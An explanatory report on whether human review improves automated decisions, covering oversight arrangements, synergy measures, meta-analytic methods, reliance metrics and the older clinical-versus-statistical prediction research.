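# Human-in-the-loop versus fully autonomous systems: what meta-analyses show about reliability and decision quality

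## What is compared when a supervised system is set against an automated one?

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine gives an output and a person then reviews it, changes it or makes the decision. In a fully automated system, the output takes effect without a person deciding on the individual case. The choice between the two comes up wherever software takes part in decisions, such as who gets a loan, whether a scan shows a tumour, or which benefit claims are approved. Psychologists were comparing clinicians with statistical formulas by the middle of the twentieth century, and in the 2020s researchers in computing, medicine and management have run well over a hundred experiments with AI. Researchers usually summarise such a body of work with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate.

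Adding a human reviewer to an automated system does not necessarily make it more reliable, though many people expect the reviewer to catch the machine's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as at least one person monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. It counts oversight as effective only if that involvement has a real, positive impact on outcomes, and it lists the belief that human and machine work better together among flawed assumptions. A comparison therefore has to measure what the reviewer adds, and the result depends on what the supervised system is compared with.

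### Where the person stands

"Human in the loop" covers jobs that have little in common. Often a person makes the final choice using a machine's output as advice. For example, in 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers then decided between custody and rehabilitation.

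In other systems, the machine's output stands unless a person blocks it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but according to the EDPS, heavy workloads, limited training and a lack of guidelines kept them from doing so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

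Advice and veto differ formally in what happens if the person does nothing, but the difference can disappear in practice. Durham's officers often accepted HART's rating, and if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

A person can also watch a process that runs by itself and step in when something looks wrong, which some writers call being "on the loop". The safety driver in a self-driving test car has this job. People in this role normally make no decisions, and staying alert is hard. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, according to investigators, was watching a television show on her phone.

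Finally, a system may operate without a person in the loop. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as examples where nobody could act in time. People use their judgment to design these systems, test them beforehand and monitor them across many uses, but not to decide individual cases.

Engineers have often placed these arrangements on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 list had ten levels, from human control to computer autonomy, and the six levels for self-driving cars form a similar scale. Shneiderman objects that a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control, when a good design can provide high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision. He also describes an earlier refinement that divides automation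 into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This lets a designer automate the analysis and leave the choice to a person.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) point out that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. A radiologist who sees a suggested diagnosis, for example, is no longer doing the job she did without it. Researchers therefore have to test her and the machine together, because averaging their separate scores won't show how well they perform as a pair.

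Most of the recent evidence comes from one of these arrangements. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The averages therefore apply mainly to people who take advice from a machine, much less to a clerk with a veto, and hardly at all to a driver who monitors.

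### Three arms and three differences

To compare a supervised system with an automated one, an experiment needs three arms, meaning three conditions under which the same task gets done: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone arm need not involve any participants, since researchers can simply score the machine's outputs on the cases. Write H for the average performance of the humans alone, A for the AI alone and C for the combination, with higher numbers better. Then:

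- gain over the human alone = C − H
- gain over the AI alone = C − A
- synergy = C − max(H, A)

Here max(H, A) is the performance of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. Researchers call C − H "human augmentation" and C − A "AI augmentation". Vaccaro and colleagues use "negative synergy" only for a combination that does worse than both the human and the AI, but synergy as defined above is already negative when the combination does worse than the better of the two.

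Suppose that the AI is better than the person and the combination lands in between, so that H < C < A. Then C − H is positive and C − A is negative. Since max(H, A) is A, synergy is negative too. "The AI improved people's decisions" and "people made the AI's decisions worse" are then both true of the same data. A line of algebra shows how far apart the two can drift:

C − H = (C − A) + (A − H)

The supervised system's gain over the human alone (C − H) includes the AI's own lead over the human (A − H), to which supervision contributes nothing. If a reviewer approves every output unread, the supervised system performs exactly as the AI alone does (C = A), so its gain over the human alone is the AI's entire lead. A positive C − H is therefore no evidence that supervision has any effect, which C − A tests directly.

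Which difference matters depends on which arrangements are possible. Where the law requires a physician to decide, the hospital only needs to know whether the AI helps her, so C − H is the useful measure. Vaccaro and colleagues defend it for cases like this, in which legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. An agency that already runs an automated process and is considering hiring reviewers needs C − A. Synergy is the right test for someone who is free to pick any of the three arrangements.

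Average synergy across experiments can be negative even when the combination outperforms both the human and the AI on average. Suppose the combination scores 14 points above the human and 4 below the AI in one experiment, and 14 above the AI and 4 below the human in another. Its average gain is 5 points over each, but average synergy is −4 because synergy compares the combination with whichever did better alone in each experiment. The negative average synergy that Vaccaro and colleagues found therefore does not by itself imply that the combinations did worse than the AI on average.

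### One design, opposite answers

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, ran a study in which the differences were positive in some comparisons and negative in others. They recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person 30 items from one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds in photographs. For each task, 25 people worked without AI. Another 25 saw the AI's answers after reading that it was 90% accurate. A third group of 25 received the same information, plus a note on the 10 items of a type where the AI was weak, describing how poorly it did on that type.

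The AI was a mock-up, and the researchers planted its errors. It was wrong on 1 of 20 ordinary items, 3 of 5 items from one difficult group and 4 of 5 from another. It therefore got 22 of 30 items right, or 73%, in every task. The three differences below use the scores that Vaccaro and colleagues took from the study.

| Task | AI alone (A) | People alone (H) | Together (C) | C − H | C − A | Synergy |
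|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |

On the hotel reviews, participants working with the AI scored 14 points higher than people working alone but 4 points lower than the AI alone, so they would have gained 18 points by copying its every answer. The AI got 22 reviews right and the participants working with it got just under 21, which means their overrides (decisions that depart from the machine's recommendation) spoiled slightly more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. On the birds, participants working with the AI got 27 right, fixing a net five of the AI's eight errors.

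The combined scores appear to come from the participants who saw notes about the AI's weak spots as well as its answers. Cabrera and colleagues estimate the difference between that group and the people without AI at 6 to 22 points for the reviews and 0 to 16 for the birds, and the midpoints, 14 and 8, match the table to within rounding. People who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than people with no AI on either task, and they did worse on two similar kinds of woodpecker, where the AI was wrong four times out of five. On birds, the combination beat both the human and the AI only when people also knew where the AI tended to fail.

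With satellite images, by contrast, overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. People working alone were right about 90% of the time, so an AI that was right 73% of the time could do little to help them.

Two features of the design affect how to interpret C − A here. First, a third of the items came from groups the researchers had chosen as weak spots for the AI, which was right 95% of the time on the rest. The 73% applies to this particular mix of cases, and with fewer hard ones the AI alone would have been much harder to beat. Second, participants believed the AI was 90% accurate. Cabrera and colleagues argue that this should not affect their findings, since everyone who saw the AI got the same false figure. That argument is fair for a comparison between two groups who both had the AI, but weaker for the comparison with the AI alone, because people who knew the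 true accuracy might have overridden it more often, which could have improved or worsened their results.

### What a meta-analysis does with such results

With 25 people in a group, a difference of a few points can easily be luck. Researchers combine studies in a meta-analysis to reduce this risk, starting with a rule for which studies to include. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases, found 5,126 papers and included 74. They required a quantitative result for all three arms, and enough detail to compute an effect and its uncertainty. The inclusion rule determines which questions the analysis can answer. Many experiments report only people with AI and people without it, so C − A can't be calculated from them, even when they are pooled.

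Next, the analysts convert each result into an effect size on a common scale, in this case Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. Many of the 106 experiments tested several versions of a system or scored performance in more than one way, so the analysts had 370 effects.

A meta-analysis then combines the effects into a weighted average, because a result from 500 people deserves more trust than a result from 20. In the simplest version, each effect y gets the weight w = 1/v, where v is the variance due to sampling error, and the pooled effect is the sum of all the w × y divided by the sum of the w. For example, if a small study has an effect of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04, and a larger one has an effect of −0.2 and a variance of 0.01, the weights are 25 and 100, and the pooled effect is −0.04. Its 95%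 confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.14. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

That calculation assumes that both studies estimate the same true effect and differ only by chance. The assumption is hard to believe for experiments on hotel reviews, birds and antidepressants. Variation in the true effect from study to study is called heterogeneity. A random-effects model allows for it by treating the true effects as spread around an average. The model estimates their variance, written τ², and adds it to each study's own variance, so that w = 1/(v + τ²). If τ² is 0.30 in the invented example, the weights become 2.9 and 3.2, nearly equal. The pooled effect moves from −0.04 to 0.18, so changing the assumption about why the studies disagree reverses the sign of the result, even though the data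 are the same. The interval widens to run from about −0.6 to 1.0.

Vaccaro and colleagues used a random-effects model with an extra level because several effects from one experiment may share a control group and so are not independent. The model separates sampling error from variation within experiments and variation between them. A confidence interval from such a model describes the average effect. Adding studies can narrow that interval while the effects remain far apart, so the average may be of little use to a hospital that wants to know what will happen in its own wards.

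Analysts look for moderators, which are features of studies that go with larger or smaller effects. They might ask whether synergy is higher when participants are experts, or when the AI explains its answer. The usual tool is meta-regression, which relates effect sizes to a feature across studies. Even if each experiment assigns its participants to groups at random, the features of the experiments are not randomly assigned. Studies with expert participants may also use harder cases or better AI, so a difference between experts and crowdworkers could come from expertise, the cases or the AI.

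## How are reliability and decision quality measured?

A meta-analysis can combine only the outcomes that researchers measured in the original experiments. "Reliable" has three meanings in this research, and each requires a different type of measurement.

### Consistency, correctness and failures in use

Psychologists and statisticians usually use "reliability" to mean consistency, which is making the same decision on the same case. They test it by giving one judge the same cases twice (test-retest reliability) or by comparing two judges' answers to the same cases (inter-rater agreement). A fixed formula always gives the same output for the same inputs, but a loan officer may decide the same application differently at the end of a long day.

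A process can be consistent but wrong. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gave most of the work of a meta-analysis to AI agents that find papers, screen them and extract the results. They checked the agents by having an AI model from a different family repeat the decisions on random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. They caution that this does not establish accuracy, since different models may make similar errors. Some agreement would also occur by chance. The screening agent accepted about 16% of all records, and two screeners who each accepted 16% at random would agree about 73% of the time (0.16² + 0.84²). Cohen's kappa, a common correction for this, sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, which turns the 90% into roughly 0.6.

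Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually define reliability as the share of a machine's outputs that are correct. By that definition, the mock-up AI in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment was 73% reliable on the mix of cases it was given.

Engineers who run a system often use "reliability" to mean the rate of failures in use, such as crashes per million miles. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 meta-analysis, a referee argued that people insist on supervision in high-stakes settings because they worry about edge cases, which average performance does not capture, and that error rates of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a software system. Short experiments can hardly measure such rates. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some studies score performance on as many as 500 images and others on as few as 15. If a machine fails on one case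 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures is 61% in a test of 500 cases and 98.5% in a test of 15.

Both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues pool average task performance. In the 2024 analysis, 315 of the 370 effects come from decision tasks that researchers scored by accuracy, which is reliability in the human-factors sense. The other 55 come from creation tasks, such as writing, or use other measures. Neither analysis treats consistency or the rate of failures in use as a separate outcome. A positive average could therefore support the claim that reviewers make a system's answers correct more often, but not that they make the system more consistent or prevent rare disasters.

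### Scoring a decision

Most measures of decision quality start from a table that sets decisions against the truth. Suppose that an AI reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour (all the numbers are invented):

| | Tumour | No tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| AI does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: (80 + 810) / 1,000 = 89%.
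- Sensitivity is the share of tumours that the AI flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy scans that it leaves alone: 810 / 900 = 90%.

An AI that never flagged anything would miss every tumour but have an accuracy of 90%, one percentage point higher than this AI's. Accuracy depends heavily on how common the condition is, so medical researchers usually report sensitivity and specificity, which some medical meta-analyses pool.

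Now suppose a radiologist checks the 830 scans the AI did not flag. She finds 10 of the 20 missed tumours and wrongly flags 30 healthy scans. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, specificity falls from 90% to about 87%, and accuracy falls from 89% to 87%. Adding the radiologist therefore lowers performance by 2 points if the researcher measures accuracy, but raises it by 10 points if the researcher measures sensitivity. Many hospitals would accept 30 more false alarms to find 10 more tumours, but accuracy gives a false alarm and a missed tumour equal weight.

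If the AI gives each scan a score instead of a yes or no, the hospital can make a similar trade without a radiologist by lowering the threshold for flagging a scan. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a tumour scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

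AUC suits machines better than people, who often answer only yes or no. A yes-or-no reader gives a single point on the graph. Joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners gives an area of (sensitivity + specificity) / 2, or 0.85 for a reader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. An AI whose curve bulges upward through the same point performs exactly as well as the reader at that threshold, but it has a larger area because its answers are more detailed.

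Forecasts of a quantity, such as a student's later grades, need a different measure. Older research on statistical prediction often used the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a forecaster who puts every student 10 points too high still gets a 1. That error doesn't change who gets in when a college admits the top hundred applicants, but when it admits everyone above a fixed mark, the error can let in students who will fall below it.

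All of these measures require knowing the right answer, but sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from observing it. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have offended after release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) therefore evaluates decisions against the "baseline potential outcome", which in this example is what would happen if the judge released the defendant. It then uses standard classification metrics to compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI.

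There is no single right way to write a summary or an advertisement, so researchers ask people to rate them. In one experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 for the AI's own summaries and 5.8 for those that people wrote alone. But if two raters would give the same summary a 4 and a 7, a difference of 0.3 could easily reflect who did the rating. Consistency between raters therefore matters even in studies that don't report it.

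Researchers also measure time. A machine usually finishes in seconds, so having a person check its work almost always slows the process. The referee for Nature Human Behaviour made this point about the original manuscript, which included experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3, an early large language model. Those experiments scored speed, provided that more than 80% of submissions were correct. A threshold like this keeps people from scoring well by rushing, but raising correctness from 81% to 99%, where a reviewer might be most useful, doesn't improve the score. The authors later dropped these experiments.

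### Accepting and overriding

Accuracy shows how well a supervised system did, but not what the person contributed. To find out, researchers count how often people accept or override the machine when it is right and when it is wrong. Here are invented counts for 100 cases with two possible answers each:

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 72 correct acceptances | 14 incorrect acceptances |
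| Person overrides | 8 incorrect overrides | 6 correct overrides |

The person gets 72 + 6 = 78 answers correct, two fewer than the AI. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right one, so her gain over the AI alone is her correct overrides minus her incorrect ones.

A reviewer improves on the AI's accuracy only if her overrides are selective enough. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and she overrides a share u of its wrong outputs and a share s of its right ones. Her gain over the AI alone is (1 − a)u − as, which is positive only if u/s is greater than a/(1 − a). In the table she overrides 30% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, so she is three times as likely to override a wrong output. With an AI that is 80% accurate, she needs to be more than four times as likely. This threshold rises to 19 times at 95% accuracy and 99 times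 at 99%. A reviewer with the same skill at spotting errors can therefore make a mediocre system more accurate but a good one less accurate.

Researchers usually count accepting a wrong recommendation as over-reliance and rejecting a correct one as under-reliance (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024). By these definitions, the person in the table mainly over-relies on the AI, since 14 of her 22 errors come from accepting wrong outputs. Yet she would have scored higher by accepting everything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that experiments often produce this contradiction. The team does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people followed it too rarely, but the error counts suggest that they followed it too often.

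The usual counts also treat people as relying on the AI when they would have given the same answer anyway, so some researchers ask for people's own answers before showing them the AI's. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes a framework of this kind by Schemmer and colleagues, which has two measures. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the proportion in which they keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. A reviewer who copies every output scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

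### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two mistakes. A person can follow the AI too often or too rarely, or follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks between the two answers.

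In an invented example, a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 two-option questions. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and only the person is right on 10. The person therefore scores 70 alone and the AI scores 80, and they disagree on 30 questions. The person then sees the AI's answers and makes final choices. In the 30 disagreements, she follows the AI 15 times and is right in 11 of them, and she keeps her own answer 15 times and is right in 6.

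| Quantity | How it arises | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow whichever is better alone, here the AI | 80 |
| Benchmark | Pick the right source in every disagreement | 90 |
| Benchmark at her reliance level | Follow the AI in only 15 disagreements, but the best 15 | 85 |
| Actual score | Follow the AI in the 15 disagreements she chose | 77 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, but the person follows it in only 15, so she under-relies on it. Even if she chose those 15 cases perfectly, she would lose 5 points (90 − 85), which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 8 points (85 − 77) are discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the AI's judgment is better than hers. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining her judgment with the AI's could add, here 10 points, to get 0.5 and 0.8. Urging her to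 trust the AI more would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of three published experiments shows why the distinction matters. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that they did, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, and people achieved only a small part of the available gain. General warnings about the AI's accuracy would therefore do little good, but information about where it tends to fail might help, as it did for the bird images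 in Cabrera and colleagues' study.

In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, combining human and AI judgments could hardly have improved decisions. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have learned little from the participants' answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together. A negative result from such a study reflects the choice of task more than the value of human review.

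The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction straight away. People who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The researchers' own analysis had found no clear difference between the groups.

The framework's benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because nobody can know from one example how predictable its answer was. In their main results, Guo and colleagues use an upper bound that treats each observed answer as knowable, which can make people's judgment look worse than it was. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. The method also requires a choice between two answers, so it does not fit numerical forecasts,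 where people often settle somewhere in between. Although the framework defines the two losses separately, Guo and colleagues accept that trying to reduce one will probably affect the other.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled performance scores, not these losses. The average gain they report over the AI alone can show whether people improved on the AI, but not whether those who fell short trusted it too little or in the wrong cases.

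### Hedges' g, worked through

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues explain that they chose Hedges' g for its small-sample correction and because it has no units, which lets them pool accuracy with ratings and minutes. The usual formula for two separate groups is:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two average scores and s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between participants. With group sizes n₁ and n₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂:

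s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

J = 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1)

In the hotel-review task, accuracy fell from 73% to 69%, a difference of −4 points. If each arm had 50 people and a standard deviation of 10 (both invented figures), dividing the difference by the standard deviation would give −4/10 = −0.40. Multiplying that by the correction factor J, which is 1 − 3/391, or about 0.992, gives a g of about −0.40. With a standard deviation of 5, also invented, g would be about −0.79. By the usual convention, values around 0.2 are small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the same four-point loss would be fairly small with the first standard deviation and large with the second.

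Because g divides a loss by the spread in participants' scores, the same loss looks larger when participants perform similarly. Specialists with the same training may have a narrow spread, and a mixed group of online workers a wide one. Dividing by the spread cannot change the sign of a single result, but it can change the average of several. Suppose one study finds a 4-point gain with a spread of 10 and another finds a 4-point loss with a spread of 5. The average is zero in points, but in units of g the results are +0.40 and −0.79, with a simple average of about −0.20.

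The number of cases in the test also affects the spread of scores. If every participant has a 70% chance of being right on each case, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 12 points over 15 cases and about 2 points over 500. A 4-point loss would then give a g of about −0.3 in the short test and about −2 in the long one. Real participants also differ in skill, which makes the difference between the two tests less extreme. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their weights do not account for differences in how precisely studies measured each participant.

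The analysts reverse the sign for time and error rates, where lower is better, so that a positive g always means better performance. If a reviewer lowers accuracy by a g of 0.4 and an interface improves speed by the same amount, the average is zero, even for a task like reading scans, where accuracy may matter more than speed. *AutoAnalysis* warns that standardising does not make gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality equivalent for practical decisions.

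The standard deviation is harder to define for the AI alone, because people in an experiment have different scores but an AI that classifies a fixed set of images may have just one. In the supplement to their 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues define the mean and standard deviation the same way for all three arms. They average each participant's results over the cases, then take the mean and standard deviation across participants. They give no rule for an AI with a single score. Their section on effect sizes explains the reversed signs and the labels for small, medium and large effects, but does not give a formula for g.

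The choice can change g. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, suppose that 73 is the AI's only score. Using only the people's standard deviation gives a g of roughly −0.4, while treating the AI as 50 participants with identical scores gives a pooled standard deviation of about 7.1 and a g of about −0.56. If participants saw different random selections of cases, the AI would have a separate score for each selection and therefore its own standard deviation. The problem can affect the gain over the AI alone, and also synergy when the AI outperforms the human, as it did in 249 of the 370 effects. It does not affect the gain over the human alone. Vaccaro and colleagues have made their data and code public, so others can check what they did.

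A ratio of means has its own problems. Vaccaro and colleagues originally used one, but replaced it with Hedges' g after a referee advised them to give the ratio less emphasis. A ratio does not depend on the spread of the data, but *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, the earlier version of their paper, notes in its supplement that it requires a scale with a true zero. Fahrenheit has no true zero, so 100°F is not twice as hot as 50°F. Even with a true zero, the result depends on whether the researcher counts correct answers or errors. A fall in accuracy from 73% to 69% is a 5% drop in correct answers and a 15% rise in errors.

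Neither g nor a simple difference in accuracy accounts for how much harder it is to improve when accuracy is already high. Going from 50% to 54% and from 95% to 99% are both gains of four points, but the second removes four-fifths of the errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers consider a non-linear scale in such cases.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) uses item response theory, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, instead of relying on average scores. The model separates how well people solve problems alone from how well they work with AI. Riedl and Weidmann found significant synergy in benchmark data from 667 people. People who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with AI, but not alone. The method requires results for individual questions, but many published experiments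 report only averages and spreads.

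## What did meta-analyses of statistical prediction find before modern AI?

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book on how best to predict what people will do, such as whether a student will get good grades or a prisoner will break parole. He compared clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts about a person and forms a judgment, with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule or formula combines the facts with no human judgment on the individual case. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, Meehl made this comparison central to applied psychology and defended it against many objections.

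About 20 studies existed at the time. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did as well as or better than the clinicians, even though the clinicians often had extra data.

A mechanical rule can be as simple as averaging an applicant's test scores. It can also be a regression equation, which gives each fact a weight estimated from past cases. People may still supply the inputs. In many hiring studies, interviewers and assessors rated the applicants, and the formula only combined their ratings. The comparison therefore covers one step of the decision, combining the information, and is narrower than a comparison between people and full automation.

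### How often did the formula win?

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies from across human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%, so the two performed similarly in roughly half. Meehl made a stronger claim in a 1996 preface to his book, quoted by Pollock in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, saying that no more than 5% of the 136 studies he counted favoured the clinician. Even when accuracy is similar, the formula can be preferable because it is usually cheaper and more consistent.

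Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental-health practitioners. Across 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years, statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners. In the most stringent set, which had 48 effects, they were 13% more accurate. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the kind of formula and the amount of information available.

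*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas with expert judgment in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. It measured how well each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes, and excluded comparisons in which the formula had information that the experts lacked.

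Kuncel and colleagues also had to correct for a bias in favour of formulas. A regression equation is fitted to one group of people, including that group's accidental patterns, so it predicts less well for anyone else. The researchers therefore adjusted the correlations downward in two ways. The milder adjustment estimates how well the formula would predict if its designers had enough data to find the ideal weights. The stricter one estimates how well the existing weights would predict for a new group.

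| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, ideal weights | Formula, new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

With the stricter adjustment, the formula no longer beats the experts at predicting advancement or academic outcomes other than grades, though the experts don't beat it on any outcome. Kuncel and colleagues' claim that formulas improve the prediction of job performance by more than 50% relies on the milder adjustment (0.44 / 0.28 = 1.57). With the stricter one, the improvement is 43%. Neither figure is comparable with the 10% and 13% in the other two meta-analyses, because a correlation that is 50% higher doesn't mean 50% more correct decisions.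 Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring 30% of its applicants loses about a quarter of its selection system's improvement in the rate of acceptable hires if it relies on expert judgment to combine the data.

The individual results are more one-sided than the averages. Before any adjustment, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, though sometimes only narrowly. In one of two groups of students that Sarbin studied in 1943, for example, the correlation was 0.70 for a regression equation and 0.69 for counsellors. The experts did better only in a sample of 38 graduate students, where the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

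Fitted weights can't explain all of these wins. In eight of the comparisons, all from workplaces, the formula weighted every score equally and still beat the experts each time, by 0.07 to 0.17.

### Why do experts lose to such simple formulas?

If an unweighted average can beat experienced assessors, the formula's advantage can't come only from clever weighting. Kuncel and colleagues explain it with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. The model treats an expert as someone who sees the outcome only through a set of cues, such as test scores and interview answers. It breaks the accuracy of her predictions into four parts:

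- P, predictability: how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome
- W, weighting: how closely the weights she uses on average match the best ones
- K, consistency: how closely her individual judgments follow her own average weights
- U, unmodelled insight: how well her departures from those weights predict what the best weighted sum misses

Each is a correlation, and together they give the correlation between her predictions and the outcome:

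accuracy = W × K × P + U × √(1 − K²) × √(1 − P²)

Suppose that P is 0.44, as for job performance, and that an expert has fairly good weights (W = 0.9), moderate consistency (K = 0.7) and no extra insight (U = 0), all three being invented values. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.44, or about 0.28, which happens to match the experts in the table. A formula that applied her own average weights the same way to every applicant would raise K to 1 and accuracy to about 0.40, so it would outperform her. Goldberg demonstrated this effect in 1970, and Kuncel and colleagues call it one of the most striking findings of lens-model research.

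Inconsistency can improve an assessor's predictions. She may give more weight to one applicant's work history because something in the interview made it important. If she is right, U is positive. In the example, U would have to be about 0.25 for her to match the best formula. Karelaia and Hogarth, whom Kuncel and colleagues cite, found in a meta-analysis of lens-model studies that U is typically zero or very small. Most of the variation in how experts weigh the cues therefore seems to be error. Kuncel and colleagues suggest averaging several experts' judgments, since errors that differ from one expert to another partly cancel out.

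Poor feedback may keep experts from correcting these errors. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives the example of Pennsylvania's parole board, which never learns how the people it keeps in prison would have behaved if released. Judges have the same problem with defendants they detain, and employers with applicants they reject. But feedback doesn't always help. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept adjusting statistical forecasts even while a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

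### Did the experts get a fair test?

In the studies Kuncel and colleagues reviewed, the experts had all the information the formula used and often more, so a lack of information doesn't explain why most of them did worse. In a 1964 study by Watley and Vance, counsellors also knew each student's age, high school and planned major. Their predictions of grades correlated 0.54 with the actual grades, compared with 0.61 for the formula's predictions. The faculty members who beat the formula did have a measure of achievement that it lacked, so extra information may sometimes help, but it clearly didn't help most of the experts enough to beat the formula.

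Critics can also object that researchers gave the experts the wrong task. A counsellor's job is to help students, and she may have had little practice at forecasting their grades. This objection is weaker for the hiring studies, in which the experts knew the jobs and organisations and were making the kind of prediction that selection requires. But a hiring panel may also care about things that a supervisor's rating leaves out, and a study that scores the panel only against that rating can't show how well the panel judged those things.

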